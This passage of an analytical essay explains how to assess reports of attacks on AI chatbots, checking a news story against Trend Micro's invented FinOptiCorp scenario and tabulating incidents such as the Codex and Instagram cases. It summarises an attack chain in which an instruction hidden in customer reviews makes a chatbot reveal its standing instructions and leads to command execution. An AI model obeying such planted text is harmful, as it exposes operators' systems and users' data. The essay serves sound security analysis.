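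Most of the vendors' reasons for secrecy concern the attack technique. After fixing a flaw, a provider can withhold the technique and still promptly tell users which feature was affected, between which dates, what an attacker could have taken and how to check for misuse. Even this notice gives a skilled attacker some idea of where to look for a related flaw, but without it, the people whose data was at risk can't protect themselves.

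### Judging a published report

A reader can usually establish what a report is worth in five steps.

1. *Find the original.* News stories change details as they pass them on. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026), for example, calls 20,225 a minimum in one paragraph and, like Meta's letter, an upper bound in another.
2. *Identify the victim.* Researchers may have attacked their own test account, a customer may have hired them to attack a live system, or outsiders may have attacked people who never agreed to it.
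3. *Work out which level the attacker reached.* "Remote code execution" in an empty sandbox is level 1, and the same words can describe control of the company's server. The reader should also check whether the researchers simulated any of the steps.
4. *See who confirmed it.* The operator, a regulator or a victim can add evidence. Ten outlets that repeat one company's blog post can't.
5. *Ask who gains from the publicity.* Security companies sell protection against what they report, hackers exaggerate their takings, and an operator would like the incident to sound small. None of this makes a claim false, but it indicates which claims need support from someone else.

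Following these steps quickly resolves one story that alarmed many people. In *AI Chatbots Exploited as Covert Gateways to Enterprise Systems*, published on 9 October, Underhill (2025) described "a sophisticated new malware campaign" that used companies' chatbots to get into their networks. He wrote that the campaign was first detected in mid-September and attributed the findings to Trend Micro, a security company. In his account, attackers hid an instruction in public web content such as customer reviews, obtained the chatbot's standing instructions and eventually ran commands on the systems behind it.

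The original is an article that Trend Micro published the day before. Trend Micro walks through the same attack on FinOptiCorp, a company it describes as "fictitious", so there was no victim. The article gives no detection date and doesn't mention a campaign. Underhill also writes that the standing instructions contain access credentials. In the original, they contain the names of internal tools, and the attackers find credentials only later, in a file on the server. Underhill describes two specific methods of surviving a restart, while Trend Micro mentions only a "persistent foothold".

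The scenario reaches level 3, but only hypothetically, and nobody outside Trend Micro could have confirmed it. The company gains from the publicity, since the second half of its article explains which of its products would have stopped each stage. The scenario is still a reasonable teaching example because every stage resembles a flaw that researchers have demonstrated elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that attackers are carrying out attacks like this.

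| Report | What happened | Level | Confirmed by | Who gains from publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Laboratory demonstration | 1, then 2 through the token | OpenAI | BeyondTrust, which sells protection for credentials |
| ChatGPT runtime | Laboratory demonstration | 1 | OpenAI | Check Point, which sells security products |
| FailMed AI | Authorised test of a live system, shown in a mock-up | 2, with an administrator's powers | Nobody by name | Quarkslab, which sells such tests |
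| Instagram | Attack by outsiders | 2 | Meta, in legal notices | Hackers who wanted attention for their methods |
| FinOptiCorp | Invented scenario | 3, on paper | Nobody | Trend Micro, which sells security products |

Incident databases need the same treatment. The OECD's *OpenAI Codex Flaw Exposed GitHub Credentials via Command Injection* (2026) classifies the Codex flaw as an "AI Incident" rather than a hazard. The explanation, marked as AI-generated, cites "realized harm or risk of harm", but BeyondTrust's work was a demonstration and the entry names no victim. Anyone who counts the database's incidents as attacks will therefore include some that never happened. They also won't find the Quarkslab customer's real weaknesses listed under its name, because they can't appear that way.

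### Rare, hidden or misclassified

The small number of known attacks could have three explanations, and the count alone can't separate them. If N attacks take place and a fraction p of them becomes public, the public knows of

K = p × N.

Suppose K, the number of attacks that have become public, is 10. Then there have been 20 attacks in total if half become public, and 1,000 if one in a hundred does.

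Attacks may really be rare. The best evidence comes from cases where someone could check. There is no sign that anyone used the ChatGPT runtime flaw maliciously, ServiceNow knew of no attacks through its impersonation flaw, and attackers had registered few of the package names that models invent, even though a list of them was public for months. Criminals also have easier methods. Segal says of the other steps in the Binance theft that "none of it required a model". The weakness of this evidence is that often only the operator can search its logs, and operators seldom publish how thoroughly they searched or how far back the logs went.

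The evidence that compromises stay hidden is stronger for flaws than for attacks. OpenAI had already identified the runtime problem internally when Check Point reported it, and Quarkslab's customer remains anonymous. The best evidence for attacks is that strangers used Meta's recovery tool for six weeks to take over thousands of accounts without Meta discovering it. If a company of that size can miss this, a small one can certainly miss a few dozen false refunds. This shows that attacks could easily stay hidden, but not how many have.

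*Misclassification* is the most clearly documented, because anyone can compare Maine's "Other" classification with the attached letter, or Binance's first statement with its second. Segal considers the theft the first large incident in which a victim's own AI tools appear in the public record, and that detail could easily have been left out. The FinOptiCorp story and the OECD entry show that cases can also be wrongly included, so misclassification distorts the list of known cases but doesn't necessarily make it too short.

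The weight each explanation deserves depends on the kind of attack. An attack that takes accounts or data from thousands of consumers is hard to hide, since victims complain, journalists investigate and breach laws apply. The public record therefore probably contains most of the attacks of that size that anyone has discovered, though it may not mention the chatbot. Their small number is fair evidence that they are uncommon. An attack that causes only a financial loss to the operator, or that quietly copies one company's files, can stay private indefinitely, so the small number of known cases is very weak evidence of how many there have been.

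A random sample would be better evidence. If independent investigators searched the logs of 300 randomly chosen chatbots with tools and found no compromise, the share of such chatbots compromised during the logged period would probably be below 1%, by the same calculation as for 300 failed attacks in a test. The investigators would need logs detailed enough to reveal a compromise, and operators willing to share them.
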